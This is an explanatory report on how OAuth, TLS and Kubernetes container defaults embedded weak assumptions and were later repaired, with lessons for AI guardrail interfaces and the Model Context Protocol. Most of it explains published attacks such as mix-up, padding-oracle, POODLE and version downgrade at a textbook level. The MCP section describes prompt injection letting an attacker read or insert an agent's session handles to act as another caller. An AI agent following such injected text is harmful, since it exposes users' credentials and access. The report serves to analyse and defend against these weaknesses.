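1. Jane chooses the honest provider. The attacker, who controls the local network, alters her unencrypted request so that the travel site registers a choice of the attacker's provider.
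2. The site directs her browser to the attacker's provider, and the attacker diverts it to the honest one.
3. Jane signs in and approves. The honest provider returns her browser to the travel site with a valid code.
4. The site sends that code to the attacker's server, because its records show that Jane is using the attacker's provider.

The attacker can then use the code to sign in to the travel site as Jane and, in some configurations, read her data at the honest provider. OAuth's security advice didn't suggest encrypting the first request, since Jane sends no password in it. Some client software could connect to any provider on demand, including a malicious one. *The Web SSO Standard OpenID Connect* (2017) reports that one such program, mod_auth_openidc, used the honest provider's access token during the attack.

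Fett, Küsters and Schmitz proposed that the provider include its identity in the response at step 3. The client compares that identity with the provider it has on record and stops if they differ. They found in a formal analysis that OAuth with this fix is secure even if the first request is unencrypted. The IETF standardised the identifier as RFC 9207 in 2022, six years after the paper. A client can also defend itself without help from providers by using a different return address for each one.

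### Scripts that could not call other sites

OAuth 2.0 included a shortcut, called the "implicit" flow, for applications that run as scripts in the browser. The authorization server puts the access token directly into the return address at step 3, so there is no code to exchange. Hardt justifies the flow as faster because it needs fewer messages. It also suited the browsers of the time, which generally stopped a script on one site from calling another site and reading the reply. A script therefore could not easily make the exchange at step 4.

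Hardt acknowledges that with this shortcut, the token may be visible to other applications on the same device and the authorization server never authenticates the client. Browsers later adopted a standard way for a server to accept calls from scripts on other sites, which removed the technical reason for the shortcut.

The replacement is the ordinary code flow with an addition called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which the IETF published in 2015 for mobile apps that cannot keep a permanent secret. The client generates a random secret v for each request. At step 1 it sends only

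c = SHA-256(v),

a fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover v. At step 4 the client sends v together with the code, and the server issues a token only if the fingerprint of v equals c. An attacker who steals the code from the return address still doesn't have v.

### Whoever holds the token may use it

Hardt acknowledges that OAuth 2.0 gives a resource server no way to check that a token belongs to the client presenting it. In 2023, the IETF published a general remedy, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), in RFC 9449.

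A DPoP client creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one. When it asks for a token, the authorization server ties the token to the matching public key. With every later request, the client sends a signed statement that gives the address, the type of request, the time and a unique number. The resource server checks the signature against the key tied to the token, so a thief with only the token cannot produce a valid statement.

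This restores much of the protection that Hammer wanted in 2010, but client and server no longer need to reconstruct an identical version of the whole request, which was the most troublesome part of the old signatures. Standard libraries can produce the statement. However, the statement does not cover the body of the request, and malware that can use the client's private key can still make requests.

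| Assumption | Main repair | Who has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever starts a request also approves it | Verifier (2009) | Clients and servers |
| A client deals with one known authorization server | Server's identity in the response (2022) | Clients and authorization servers |
| Browser scripts cannot call other sites | Code flow with PKCE | Clients and authorization servers |
| Whoever holds a token may use it | DPoP (2023) | Clients, authorization servers and resource servers |

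### Correction by added documents

None of the later repairs rewrote RFC 6749. The working group published a threat model, RFC 6819, in 2013, but only as an informational document. PKCE, the server identifier and DPoP were each published as a separate specification. In January 2025 the IETF issued *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700; Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), which updates the threat model and advises against several insecure ways of using OAuth. According to the IETF's record, the published version was the draft's twenty-ninth revision.

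Separate documents let careful companies improve their products without breaking anyone else's. But a developer who reads only the 2012 text can build something that conforms to it and is still unsafe. OAuth 2.1 is meant to solve this by combining the later advice in one replacement standard and removing features such as the implicit flow. According to the reference article *OAuth 2.1*, the first IETF draft dates to 2020 and PKCE becomes mandatory. The sixteenth revision, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), appeared in September 2026. It was still a working-group draft, which the group planned to submit for approval in December.

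*Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2025) began adding new threats to RFC 9700 less than a year after it was published. One again exploits clients that use more than one server. Some clients prove their identity by sending an authorization server a signed statement addressed to the web address where that server issues tokens. They learn this address from the server itself. A malicious server can give an honest server's address, collect the signed statement at a different address of its own and use it to impersonate the client to the honest server. The March 2026 revision lists six specifications that encourage or at least allow this form of addressing, so the faulty assumption had spread well beyond the original document.

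### Lock-in or successful repair?

Most of this history looks more like slow repair than lock-in. Engineers corrected the 2009 flaw within months. They later found ways to defend against mix-up attacks and replace the implicit flow while OAuth stayed in use. The protocol's extension points helped. RFC 6749 requires clients to ignore response fields they don't recognise, so an authorization server could start sending its identity without breaking older clients.

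Bearer tokens come closest to lock-in. OAuth 2.1 still describes them alongside tokens tied to a particular client. A company gains little from adding DPoP to its client until the servers it uses check the proofs, and a server that requires proofs rejects every older client. This coordination problem may not be the main reason that bearer tokens survive, however. Many companies may judge short-lived bearer tokens to be adequate and cheaper to run. To show lock-in, one would have to find companies that want to require DPoP but don't because their partners are not ready.

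There is some evidence of that kind for OAuth's other old features. *OAuth 2.1* reports that every major customer sign-in platform now applies the new rules to new clients by default, while keeping compatibility software for partners that still use older ones. This limits the damage, because the number of old clients can shrink without a shared deadline, but it leaves the remaining ones exposed.

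The change from OAuth 1.0 to 2.0 also suggests that the effort of converting does not by itself lock companies into a standard. The two versions are incompatible, yet companies began moving to 2.0 before it was finished because it immediately made their developers' work easier. Adopting DPoP takes similar effort, but much of its benefit goes to users, who are unlikely to notice that it has protected them from token theft.

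### What MCP inherited

The Model Context Protocol adopted OAuth in March 2025 to authorize access to remote servers. It based its rules on the OAuth 2.1 draft, so it started with PKCE and without the implicit flow. But authorization is optional. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) cites an April 2026 scan that counted 12,520 MCP services open to the public internet, and adds that the protocol does not by default require callers to prove who they are.

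The fix for mix-up attacks took longer. An MCP client may connect to many servers its developer has never heard of, which is the situation Fett, Küsters and Schmitz had warned about. Yet *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists validation of the authorization server's identity among the improvements in the July 2026 release, ten years after the attack became public and four years after the IETF standardised the check. DPoP was still on the roadmap's list of work to finish in August.

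Soria Parra and Delimarsky, MCP's lead maintainers, also identify an assumption that none of OAuth's repairs had needed to address. They write that MCP authorization is "built around a person approving access in a browser". This works when a programmer connects a coding assistant to a company database. But when an agent runs overnight in a data centre for an absent user, or passes part of its authority to other agents, nobody is there at step 2 to read the approval page. The maintainers want servers to recognise agents by identities of their own, so that developers stop relying on pasted keys and long-lived tokens, and they plan to build this on existing standards for identifying software.

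The July release may also have brought the bearer assumption back elsewhere. It removed sessions from the protocol, and applications now carry information from one tool call to the next in strings called handles. Kale points out that a handle is text in the agent's conversation, so an attacker who can read or insert text there through prompt injection may be able to use someone else's handle. To prevent this, the server must check on every request that the handle belongs to the caller.

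## What did TLS fix in place, and why did changing it take so long?

TLS (Transport Layer Security) encrypts web traffic and lets a browser check that it has reached the right site. OAuth's bearer tokens, like most online passwords and payments, depend on it for secrecy. Netscape developed TLS's predecessor, SSL, in the mid-1990s, as the cryptographer Kenny Paterson recounts in his lecture *TLS*, and the IETF published TLS 1.0 in 1999. A researcher showed in 2002 that the order in which TLS applied its protections was unsafe, but every new version until 2018 still allowed that order. By then the protocol had become hard to replace, because many servers and network devices broke connections that looked unfamiliar.

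### A hostile network between two honest computers

*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (RFC 3552; Rescorla and Korver, 2003) describes the threat model that internet protocols generally use. The attacker has nearly complete control of the network and can read, delete, alter or forge any message. The two computers at the ends are assumed to be uncompromised, because protecting against an attack from a compromised one is "extraordinarily difficult". The document adds that a threat model should state which threats are out of scope as well as which ones matter.

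The current standard, Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026), still cites that description of the attacker. If Jane checks her bank balance in a café, TLS should stop whoever runs the café's network from reading the page, changing it or posing as the bank. It doesn't protect her from malware on her laptop or a bank that misuses her data. Even when TLS works perfectly, an agent can fetch a web page containing a prompt injection that the site's owner put there.

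### How two computers agree on a version

A TLS connection starts with a handshake, which in outline works like this:

1. The client sends a ClientHello. It contains a random value, the newest TLS version the client supports, the encryption methods it accepts and a list of optional extensions.
2. The server replies with a ServerHello, which gives the newest version that both sides support and the server's choice of method.
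3. The server usually sends a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.
4. Each side sends a Finished message, a check value computed over the whole handshake. If an attacker has altered an earlier message, the values don't match and the connection ends.

TLS versions are written as a pair of numbers that continues from SSL 3.0, so TLS 1.0 is (3, 1) and TLS 1.2 is (3, 3). The designers planned for future versions. Sullivan explains in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* (December 2017) that a server that supports nothing newer than TLS 1.2 should answer an offer of (3, 8) with (3, 3) and continue. Servers must also ignore any encryption method or extension they don't recognise.

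### Authenticating before encrypting

TLS has to keep data secret and detect changes to it. To detect changes, the sender computes an authentication code, a short value that depends on the data and a secret key. In SSL and the early versions of TLS, the sender computed this code first, added padding to fill a whole number of cipher blocks, and then encrypted everything. The receiver therefore had to decrypt a message and examine its padding before finding out whether an attacker had altered it. The design relied on attackers learning nothing from how the receiver handled a bad message.

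In 2002, Serge Vaudenay showed how an attacker could read encrypted data if that assumption failed. Let C be the encrypted block that the attacker wants to read, C′ the block before it and D the decryption function. In the mode TLS used, the receiver recovers the plaintext P as

P = D(C) ⊕ C′,

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The attacker replaces C′ with a made-up block R, so the receiver computes D(C) ⊕ R instead. The last byte of a TLS message gives the length of the padding, and a value of zero means there is nothing more to check. If the receiver accepts the padding, the result most likely ended in zero, which means that R and D(C) have the same last byte. Then

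last byte of P = last byte of R ⊕ last byte of C′.

The attacker knows both values on the right. Suppose C′ ends in the byte 3B and the receiver accepts the padding when R ends in 5A. The hidden byte is then 3B ⊕ 5A = 61, the code for the letter "a". Finding it takes at most 256 attempts, and the attacker can then work backwards through the block.

The altered message still fails the authentication check, so the attack works only if the attacker can tell which check failed. TLS 1.0 defined different error messages for the two failures. It encrypted these messages, but the server's response time could still reveal which check had failed. Because TLS ends the connection after such an error, the attacker also needs a client that repeatedly sends the same secret, such as a password or login cookie.

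The IETF kept the order of operations and tried to hide which check had failed. From TLS 1.1 (2006), the standard required receivers to return the same error for bad padding and a bad authentication code, and to compute the code even when the padding was wrong. The IETF acknowledged that a timing difference would remain but judged it too small to exploit. In 2013, Nadhem AlFardan and Paterson exploited it in an attack they named Lucky Thirteen.

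POODLE, an attack that Bodo Möller and two colleagues at Google published in October 2014, exploited a cruder weakness in SSL 3.0. That version let padding bytes have almost any value, and its authentication code did not cover them. An attacker could copy an encrypted block containing part of a cookie over a block of padding. The server accepted the altered message about once in 256 attempts, and each acceptance revealed one byte of the cookie.

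A better design had been available since 2008, when TLS 1.2 introduced methods that combine encryption and authentication and reject an altered message before releasing any of its contents. But TLS 1.2 also kept the old methods, and Packt's *TLS version 1.3* counts 319 combinations of algorithms in the versions up to TLS 1.2, many of them outdated. TLS 1.3 removed every method that authenticates before encrypting, and its current text defines only five combinations.

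This long survival doesn't fit the lock-in test well. A server could offer new methods alongside the old ones, so an updated client and an updated server could use the new ones without waiting for anyone else. Operators kept the old methods mainly for clients that supported nothing better, and after each attack, patching them took less effort than replacing them. But keeping an old option could endanger even people who had upgraded, if an attacker could push their connections back to it.

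### Servers that hung up on new versions

Browser developers created such an opportunity when they introduced TLS 1.2. Some older servers disconnected when a client offered a version they didn't recognize. Sullivan writes that developers could break those websites, wait for their owners to fix them, or retry with an older version after a failure. TLS 1.2 had been out for a year, and users expect websites to keep working after a browser update, so most browsers retried with TLS 1.1, then TLS 1.0, then SSL 3.0.

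A browser can't tell whether a connection failed because the server was faulty or because an attacker interrupted it. An attacker on the network could therefore block each attempt until the browser offered only SSL 3.0, and then use POODLE. The Finished message didn't prevent this, because each retry was a new handshake in which the client really did offer the older version. By 2014 very few connections normally used SSL 3.0, but this fallback exposed most of the web to that version's flaws.

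Browsers quickly dropped SSL 3.0, which broke very few sites. Möller and Adam Langley had also proposed a marker that a client adds when it retries a connection with an older version. A server that sees the marker and supports a newer version than the client is offering can assume an attack and close the connection. The marker works only if both sides have updated, and many servers hadn't. Firefox removed the fallback in 2015 and Chrome in 2016, after most sites with faulty servers had fixed them.

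TLS 1.3's designers assumed that the problem was over and gave the new version the next number, (3, 4). In later Internet scans, more than 3% of servers disconnected when they received it. A server with this fault works normally until a client offers a newer version, so its developers get no warning. Ristic (2016), who ran a widely used testing service for TLS servers, concluded that protocols should never use explicit version numbers. He also observed that browsers get the blame when a faulty server refuses to connect.

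The working group accepted a proposal from David Benjamin, a Chrome engineer, to leave the old version field at (3, 3) permanently. A new extension would carry the real list of versions, and old servers would ignore it because they already ignored unfamiliar extensions. This worked for most servers.

### Middleboxes

In February 2017, Chrome and Firefox turned on TLS 1.3 for some of their users, and connections failed far more often than expected. For some people, TLS 1.2 worked on every website and TLS 1.3 on none. The failures were caused by middleboxes, devices between the client and the server that inspect, filter or redirect traffic for companies, schools and mobile networks. Many had been built on the assumption that TLS traffic would keep looking the way it always had. Rich Salz, in a message quoted in *Can I haz TLS 1.3 ?* (Böck, 2017), described them as doing "fail closed", meaning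 that they blocked connections they could not interpret. This is a defensible choice for a security product, but it means that improving the protocol can cause an outage. A guardrail that denies any event type it doesn't recognise would similarly obstruct new versions of its interface.

Rescorla, who edited the standard, gave the working group two options in October 2017. Browsers could fall back to TLS 1.2 after a failure, as they had "unfortunately" done before, or the group could adapt TLS 1.3 to get through the middleboxes. Chrome's developers were already trying the second option by making TLS 1.3 look more like TLS 1.2, an idea Sullivan credits to Kyle Nekritz of Facebook.

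| Trial | TLS 1.2 failures | TLS 1.3 draft 18 failures | Disguised TLS 1.3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome to Gmail, from February 2017 | 1.7% | 7.7% | Not tested |
| Firefox to Cloudflare, from February 2017 | 2.2% | 3.9% | Not tested |
| Firefox to Gmail, November–December 2017 | 1.6% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Chrome, later experiment | 1.4% | Not reported | 1.2% |

The figures in the first two rows and the last come from Sullivan. They are hard to compare because the companies used different methods and had different users, and Facebook's own trials found hardly any extra failures. The third row is the best evidence. It comes from *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment* (Rescorla, 2017), in which 160,809 copies of Firefox tried all three variants against the same Google server, five times each in shuffled order. A variant counted as failing only if all five attempts failed.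 Draft 18 had far too many extra failures to be explained by chance, while the disguised version and TLS 1.2 did not differ significantly. The sample covered only users of Firefox's test version with US English settings, so it can't show how common faulty middleboxes were worldwide, but it does show that the disguise worked on the ones these users had.

The current standard still contains the disguise:

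| Part of the handshake | What TLS 1.3 sends | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| legacy_version | 0x0303, the number for TLS 1.2 | Old servers and middleboxes see a version they know |
| supported_versions | 0x0304, the number for TLS 1.3, and any older versions on offer | New servers find the real offer, and old ones ignore it |
| legacy_session_id | A made-up 32-byte value | The client appears to be resuming an earlier connection |
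| change_cipher_spec | A dummy message that the receiver discards | Middleboxes see a step they expect |

TLS 1.3 encrypts the server's certificate, which older versions sent in readable form, so a middlebox that checks for the certificate won't find it. Making a new connection look like a resumed one solves this problem because, as Cloudflare explains, resumed connections in older versions didn't include a certificate either.

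None of these changes weakened the cryptography. Chrome turned TLS 1.3 on by default in version 65 and Firefox in version 60. The protocol's share of connections to Cloudflare's sites rose from 0.06% in December 2017 to 5–6% within months. The IETF published the standard as RFC 8446 in August 2018.

This episode is much closer to lock-in than the survival of the old encryption order. The better version existed, Cloudflare had supported it on its servers since 2016, and browser developers had working code, but they left it turned off because other companies' equipment would have broken it. The first browser to turn it on would have looked broken to its own users. The working group worked around this by making the new version compatible with the faulty equipment, but as a result some fields will probably never carry the information their positions suggest. For example, a server must now end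 the handshake if a TLS 1.3 client puts anything other than the number for TLS 1.2 in the old version field.

### Failures that the disguise could not fix

Some products still broke. Benjamin (2017) named several of them in *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome*, after Google had long declined to do so. The web pages that control some Canon printers stopped working because the printers' TLS library had used extension number 40 for an experimental feature, and the TLS 1.3 draft had assigned the same number to an essential part of its handshake. Canon planned a firmware update, but few people update their printers, so it was easier to change the standard, which now uses number 51.

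Another fault disabled a security feature for a time. When a server that supports TLS 1.3 ends up using an older version, it puts a signal in the random value in its reply, eight bytes that spell "DOWNGRD" followed by a number. A client that also supports TLS 1.3 should then close the connection, because the signal means something has interfered. Every earlier version of TLS had required inspection products to generate their own random values, but some copied the server's value into their replies instead. With the check on, browsers behind these products would have treated ordinary connections as attacks.

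Benjamin (2018), in *TLS 1.3 updates from Chrome*, traced the fault to products from Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. Google had told Cisco in December 2017, and a fix followed in August 2018. Chrome 70 therefore shipped with the check temporarily switched off for every user, most of whom had never been behind the faulty equipment. The older protection in the Finished message remained.

### Sending nonsense on purpose

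Langley compares a protocol's unused options to a door hinge that rusts because nobody opens the door. His advice, which Sullivan quotes, is to "have one joint and keep it well oiled". *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (RFC 8701; Benjamin, 2020) describes a way to follow that advice. The IETF reserved values for versions, encryption methods, extensions and several other kinds of option. These values follow a pattern, such as 0x0A0A, 0x1A1A and so on up to 0xFAFA, and no real feature will ever use them.

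A browser includes some of these meaningless values in its ClientHello. A correct server ignores them and continues, but a faulty one rejects the connection, so its developers discover the mistake in their first test with a popular browser rather than years later, when a feature needs the option. If a server selects one of the values, the browser must end the connection.

Benjamin recommends that clients choose the values at random, because developers might otherwise add an exception for one familiar value. But a client that changes them on every connection might hit a server's bug only occasionally, and an automatic retry would then hide it. Clients should therefore keep the same choice for a whole software release, which makes the failure repeatable. They also should not retry without the values, since that would let faulty servers stay in use.

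GREASE has limits. Sullivan notes that it targets servers and not middleboxes. It also missed the fault in the Canon printers, which tolerated other unknown extension numbers and failed only on the one they had used for something else. And it depends on a few widely used clients adopting it early, because a server's developer will not fix a fault that only an obscure program triggers.

### Twenty-two years of TLS 1.0

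TLS 1.0 dates from January 1999, TLS 1.1 from 2006 and TLS 1.2 from 2008. The IETF deprecated TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in March 2021 with RFC 8996, 22 years after TLS 1.0 appeared and more than 12 years after TLS 1.2. The 2026 revision of TLS 1.3 also forbids clients and servers from negotiating TLS 1.0 or 1.1.

Browsers had dropped SSL 3.0 within months because hardly anyone used it, but Sullivan estimated in 2017 that turning off TLS 1.0 in a browser would lock out around 10% of users. In October 2018, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla jointly announced that their browsers would stop supporting TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2020. The shared deadline meant that no browser would be the only one unable to open old websites, and website owners could not expect visitors to switch to a browser that still opened them. The formal deprecation came after this plan, so it mostly confirmed a decision the four companies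 had already made.

### Inspecting encrypted traffic

To check encrypted traffic for malware or leaked documents, many companies install an extra certificate authority on employees' computers. This makes browsers trust certificates issued by the company's inspection product. When an employee opens a bank's website, the browser accepts the product's certificate in place of the bank's. The product then decrypts the traffic, examines it and sends it on over a second connection.

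TLS has no role for an inspection product. Its threat model assumes two honest endpoints and a hostile network, but the product is a trusted party located where an attacker would be. Rescorla's text treats the product as a server on one connection and a client on the other, and the protocol's security analysis applies only to each connection separately. The browser can no longer check the bank's certificate or choose how to encrypt the connection to the bank, so the employee depends on the product to do both properly.

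Zakir Durumeric and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, measured how often HTTPS connections are intercepted. Each web request includes the browser's name, and each browser's ClientHello has a characteristic selection and order of methods and extensions. Inspection products usually pass on the browser's name but send their own ClientHello. If a request is labelled "Firefox" but follows a handshake that Firefox would never produce, the server can infer that something is intercepting the connection.

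| Where the researchers measured | Connections intercepted | Intercepted connections that became less secure |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 97% |
| Popular shopping sites | 6.2% | 32% |
| Cloudflare, connections from the US | 10.9% | 54% |

The last column varies partly because some visitors to ordinary websites use old browsers, and a newer inspection product can improve their connections. Firefox had strong TLS settings, so almost any product between it and the website weakened the connection. The method would miss a product that closely imitated the browser's handshake, and the proportions probably differ today. But the results make it hard to defend the assumption that a trusted inspector leaves security unchanged.

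The inspection products also caused some of the ossification described above. Cisco's Firepower, for example, removed some unknown items from the browser's ClientHello but forwarded others, including the offer of TLS 1.3, so the server would accept a version that the device couldn't handle. If the device had written its own ClientHello, as the standard requires, both connections would have used TLS 1.2 without trouble. Guardrail interfaces have an advantage because they define where the inspector sits and what message format it uses, so its developers don't have to guess what the traffic will look like.

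### The dispute over visibility

TLS 1.3 removed a less intrusive method that some companies used to monitor traffic. In older versions, a client could choose a secret and encrypt it with the server's long-term RSA key. Anyone with a copy of that key could decrypt recorded traffic, so banks and other firms gave copies to monitoring tools inside their own networks. TLS 1.3 requires temporary keys for each connection that uses public-key cryptography. This provides forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals the server's long-term key cannot use it to decrypt traffic recorded before the theft.

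TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS* reproduces an objection addressed to Paterson by Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology policy division of a US financial industry group. It also includes the argument that some industries cannot do without passive monitoring and that losing it could slow the adoption of TLS 1.3. The companies doing this monitoring owned the servers and were reading their own traffic, often to find intruders or diagnose faults. Paterson refused and pointed out that the working group had removed the RSA method about a dozen drafts earlier. The banks relied on passive monitoring, which TLS had never promised to support, and they had not followed the drafts closely enough to defend it.

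Opponents of allowing such decryption argue that a standard cannot limit it to well-meaning companies. A criminal or foreign government with a stolen key could decrypt years of recorded traffic just as easily. Companies can instead collect data on the servers themselves or use an inspection product that fully terminates each connection, although these options can cost more and require changes to many systems. In 2018 the European standards body ETSI published a variant of TLS 1.3 in which a server reuses one key-exchange value, so that monitoring tools can hold the matching key. The 2026 revision of TLS 1.3 forbids such reuse between connections.

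Both camps have since questioned the assumption that the ends are honest. *A User-Focused Internet Threat Model* (Lazanski, 2023) argues that the IETF has made many defensive systems obsolete without much thought for cyber defence, while malware and ransomware attack the ends directly. *RFC 3552 additions* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020) also says that the threat model may not entirely match today's reality. But Arkko is concerned with ends that are malicious or whose interests differ from their users', which could include the website or app itself. An inspector on the network may help if an employee's laptop has malware, but it is little help against a service that collects too much data, and it gives one more party access to that data.

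### Analysis before publication

*Reactive and proactive standardisation of TLS* (Paterson and van der Merwe, 2016) compares how the IETF developed successive versions of TLS. For TLS 1.2 and earlier, the working group published a standard, researchers attacked it, and the group issued repairs, as it did after Vaudenay's attack. For TLS 1.3, the group invited analysis first. Van der Merwe's thesis, *An analysis of the transport layer security protocol*, calls this "analysis-prior-to-deployment" and attributes the new version to a run of increasingly practical attacks since 2008 and to pressure to make TLS faster.

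Cremers, Horvat and colleagues built a formal model of draft 10 and used software to search for attacks on it. When they added a proposed feature that let a client prove its identity later in a connection, they found that an attacker could impersonate the client because the client's signature did not cover enough of the preceding handshake. The working group could fix this by editing the draft, since there were no deployed systems to update. The researchers later modelled draft 21 as well.

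Eight years of use suggest that the process worked. Rescorla describes the 2026 revision as a minor update that keeps the same version number and is compatible with the 2018 text. Early analysis was not the only reason, since the group also removed many old features that had caused trouble, and researchers had better tools than in 1999.

Formal analysis did not reveal the middlebox problem, though. A model of TLS contains a client, a server and an attacker who follow stated rules, but no printers or badly written proxies. Browser developers found those faults by running drafts on real networks, more than a year before the final standard. They could do this because two browsers reached a large share of the web's users and the developers could turn an experiment off remotely.

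## What did container security standards assume, and which defaults were later reversed?

A container runs an application in its own isolated part of a Linux server. Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running containers across many servers, can have an outside program approve, alter or reject each change to the system. This makes it the closest precedent for a guardrail interface. TLS was hard to change because products from many companies had to keep working together. A single open-source project controls Kubernetes, yet two of its weak defaults have remained in place for years. The project reversed a third, which determined what happens when an outside check fails.

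### Processes that share a kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls access to memory, files and the network. A virtual machine has its own kernel, but a container is only a group of ordinary processes that the server's kernel keeps apart from the rest. Linux does this with several features:

- Namespaces give processes their own view of a resource, such as the file system, the network or the list of running programs.
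- Control groups limit how much memory and processor time they can use.
- Capabilities divide the powers of root, the all-powerful administrator account, so that a process can have some of them without the others.
- Seccomp filters restrict system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel when it wants to open a file, for example.

The kernel enforces all of these limits, so a flaw in it can let a process escape its container and take over the server and every other container on it. A company running only its own software may accept this risk, because that software may have bugs but wasn't written to escape. The risk is greater if an attacker breaks into one of the applications, or if the company runs code written by its customers. Using ordinary containers therefore means assuming that the kernel is sound and that the software inside is mostly not malicious.

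### Fields without safe values

Docker popularised containers from 2013, and in 2015 it and other companies founded the Open Container Initiative (OCI) to standardise them. The OCI's runtime specification defines a configuration file for the runtime, the program that creates containers. According to OCI documentation, the aim is a consistent environment across runtimes. *Linux Container Configuration*, the part that covers Linux, has fields for namespaces, system-call filters and other kernel features, while the list of capabilities is in the general configuration.

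The specification defines how to request restrictions but leaves the choice to whoever writes the configuration file. The filter field is optional, and without it the runtime applies no filter. If the file doesn't specify a separate network namespace, the container uses the runtime's. A file that grants every capability and includes no filter is still valid.

This flexibility makes sense because a web server and a tool for diagnosing kernel faults need very different permissions. But few developers fill in these fields themselves. Products such as Docker and Kubernetes generate the file, so their defaults determine how well most containers are isolated.

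Adding a mandatory restriction later would also be difficult. The Open Container Initiative promises compatibility within each major version, so a configuration written for version 1.1 must work with any runtime that supports 1.1 or later. If version 1.2 had required a filter, valid 1.1 configurations without one would have stopped working.

### System-call filters

Docker has applied a seccomp filter by default since version 1.10, released in February 2016. The filter blocks several dozen system calls that ordinary applications rarely need. Kubernetes left containers unfiltered unless someone requested a filter, even when it used Docker to run them. Trend Micro attributes this default to "historical reasons" in its documentation of a security checklist for Google's Kubernetes service.

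This difference mattered for CVE-2022-0185, a Linux flaw disclosed in January 2022. A process needed administrative powers over file systems to reach the faulty code, and it could get them through a system call that created a new user namespace. Docker's default filter blocked that call, but an unfiltered Kubernetes container could make it. In *The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks (in Kubernetes)*, Noble (2022) suggests using admission checks to keep servers with this flaw out of a cluster, the group of servers that Kubernetes manages together.

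Kubernetes' *KEP-135*, one of the project's numbered enhancement proposals, lets operators choose "Unconfined" for no filter, "RuntimeDefault" for the runtime's own filter or "Localhost" for a custom one. *KEP-2413* (2021) proposed making RuntimeDefault the default for every workload. It warned that some applications might fail, because they had always run unfiltered and might depend on a call that the filter blocks. It therefore made the new default an option that administrators must turn on for each server. The option appeared in version 1.22 in August 2021 and became stable in version 1.27 in 2023, but Kubernetes still applies no filter unless somebody configures one.

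In Kubernetes' public discussion *Kubelet option to enable seccomp by default*, a developer asked whether filtering would ever become "literally" the default. The answer was no, because the change could break existing workloads during upgrades. This concern is reasonable, since an application might make a blocked system call only once a month and a short test would miss it. The proposal recommends testing applications first, if necessary with a filter that records forbidden calls without blocking them, and then turning on the real filter one server at a time. Careful operators can follow this procedure, but a default mainly protects operators who don't take such steps.

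Two clusters that both use RuntimeDefault can also have different protection, because the filters may vary between runtimes and types of hardware (Kubernetes, 2021). Administrators can replace the default filter in CRI-O but not in containerd, both widely used runtimes. KEP-2413 considered a single Kubernetes filter, which would have been easier to document and improve, but preferred the runtimes' existing filters because Kubernetes then had no extra file to distribute and keep compatible.

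### User namespaces

Without a user namespace, root inside a container is also root on the server, although the container's other restrictions still apply. A user namespace changes this by translating account numbers. Kubernetes' *KEP-127* describes the mapping, which for a pod, a group of one or more containers that run together, comes down to

h = b + c,

where c is an account's number inside the pod, b is the start of the block of numbers reserved for that pod and h is the number on the server. Root is always number 0. If a pod's block starts at 131,072, its root account becomes account 131,072 on the server, which has no special powers there. A process that escapes from the container can do much less damage. Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* documentation reports that several vulnerabilities rated high or critical could not be exploited when this feature was active.

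Linux has supported user namespaces since 2013, but Kubernetes added experimental support only in 2022. One obstacle was storage, because files on a disk record their owner's account number. A pod whose user namespace translated account numbers could lose access to its own files until Linux could translate file ownership as well.

| Protection | First available in Kubernetes | Stable | What a pod gets if nobody configures it |
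|---|---|---|---|
| RuntimeDefault filter for all pods on a server | 1.22, August 2021 | 1.27, April 2023 | No filter |
| User namespaces | 1.25, August 2022 | 1.36, April 2026 | The server's own account numbers |

Kubernetes (2025) described user namespaces as "enabled by default" in the title of its announcement for version 1.33, but this meant only that pods could request one without an administrator first turning on the feature. A pod gets one only if its description includes the setting "hostUsers: false", which was still the case when Kubernetes (2026) declared the feature stable in April.

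Kubernetes also runs its own management software on every server, normally as root. In September, version 1.37 turned on support for running that software inside a user namespace. The operator must still create the namespace with another tool, and some network and storage drivers may not work (Kubernetes, 2026).

Neither default meets the third condition for lock-in, because an administrator can turn on filtering, and a developer can request a user namespace for a single pod, without waiting for anyone else. The defaults remain because changing them for everyone would break some existing applications.

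### PodSecurityPolicy

A safe default gives little protection if any user can ask for an exception. Kubernetes permission rules control who may create pods, but not what those pods contain. Sable (2021), in *PodSecurityPolicy Deprecation*, points out that a pod can be a simple web server or a command prompt with full access to the underlying server. A user allowed to create the web server could therefore also create the command prompt.

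PodSecurityPolicy, available since version 1.3 in 2016, was the project's built-in answer. It worked like this:

1. An administrator wrote one or more policies, for example one that forbade containers with full access to the server.
2. The administrator used permission rules to decide which users and applications could use each policy.
3. When someone submitted a pod, Kubernetes looked for a policy that applied and that the pod satisfied. Some policies also filled in missing settings.
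4. If Kubernetes found no such policy, it rejected the pod.

The second step caused much of the trouble. A pod had to satisfy only one of the policies available to it, so a permissive policy granted too widely could cancel out a strict one. Sable reports that the system confused nearly everyone who tried it and that administrators struggled to tell which policy applied to a pod.

Kubernetes also couldn't turn the feature on for everyone, because it would reject every new pod if no policies were in place. Administrators of existing clusters had no audit mode to show which pods a policy would reject before they enforced it. Sable concluded that fixing these problems would require incompatible changes.

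Kubernetes deprecated PodSecurityPolicy in version 1.21 in April 2021 and removed it in version 1.25 in August 2022. The feature never reached stable status (Kubernetes, *PodSecurityPolicy*, 2022). Its replacement, Pod Security admission, has three fixed levels called Privileged, Baseline and Restricted. Administrators choose a level for each section of the cluster and can start with warnings or log entries before blocking anything.

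The new system is simpler and safer to introduce. Its default level, Privileged, permits everything, so Kubernetes could ship it to everyone without breaking existing pods, but it adds no protection until an administrator picks a stricter level.

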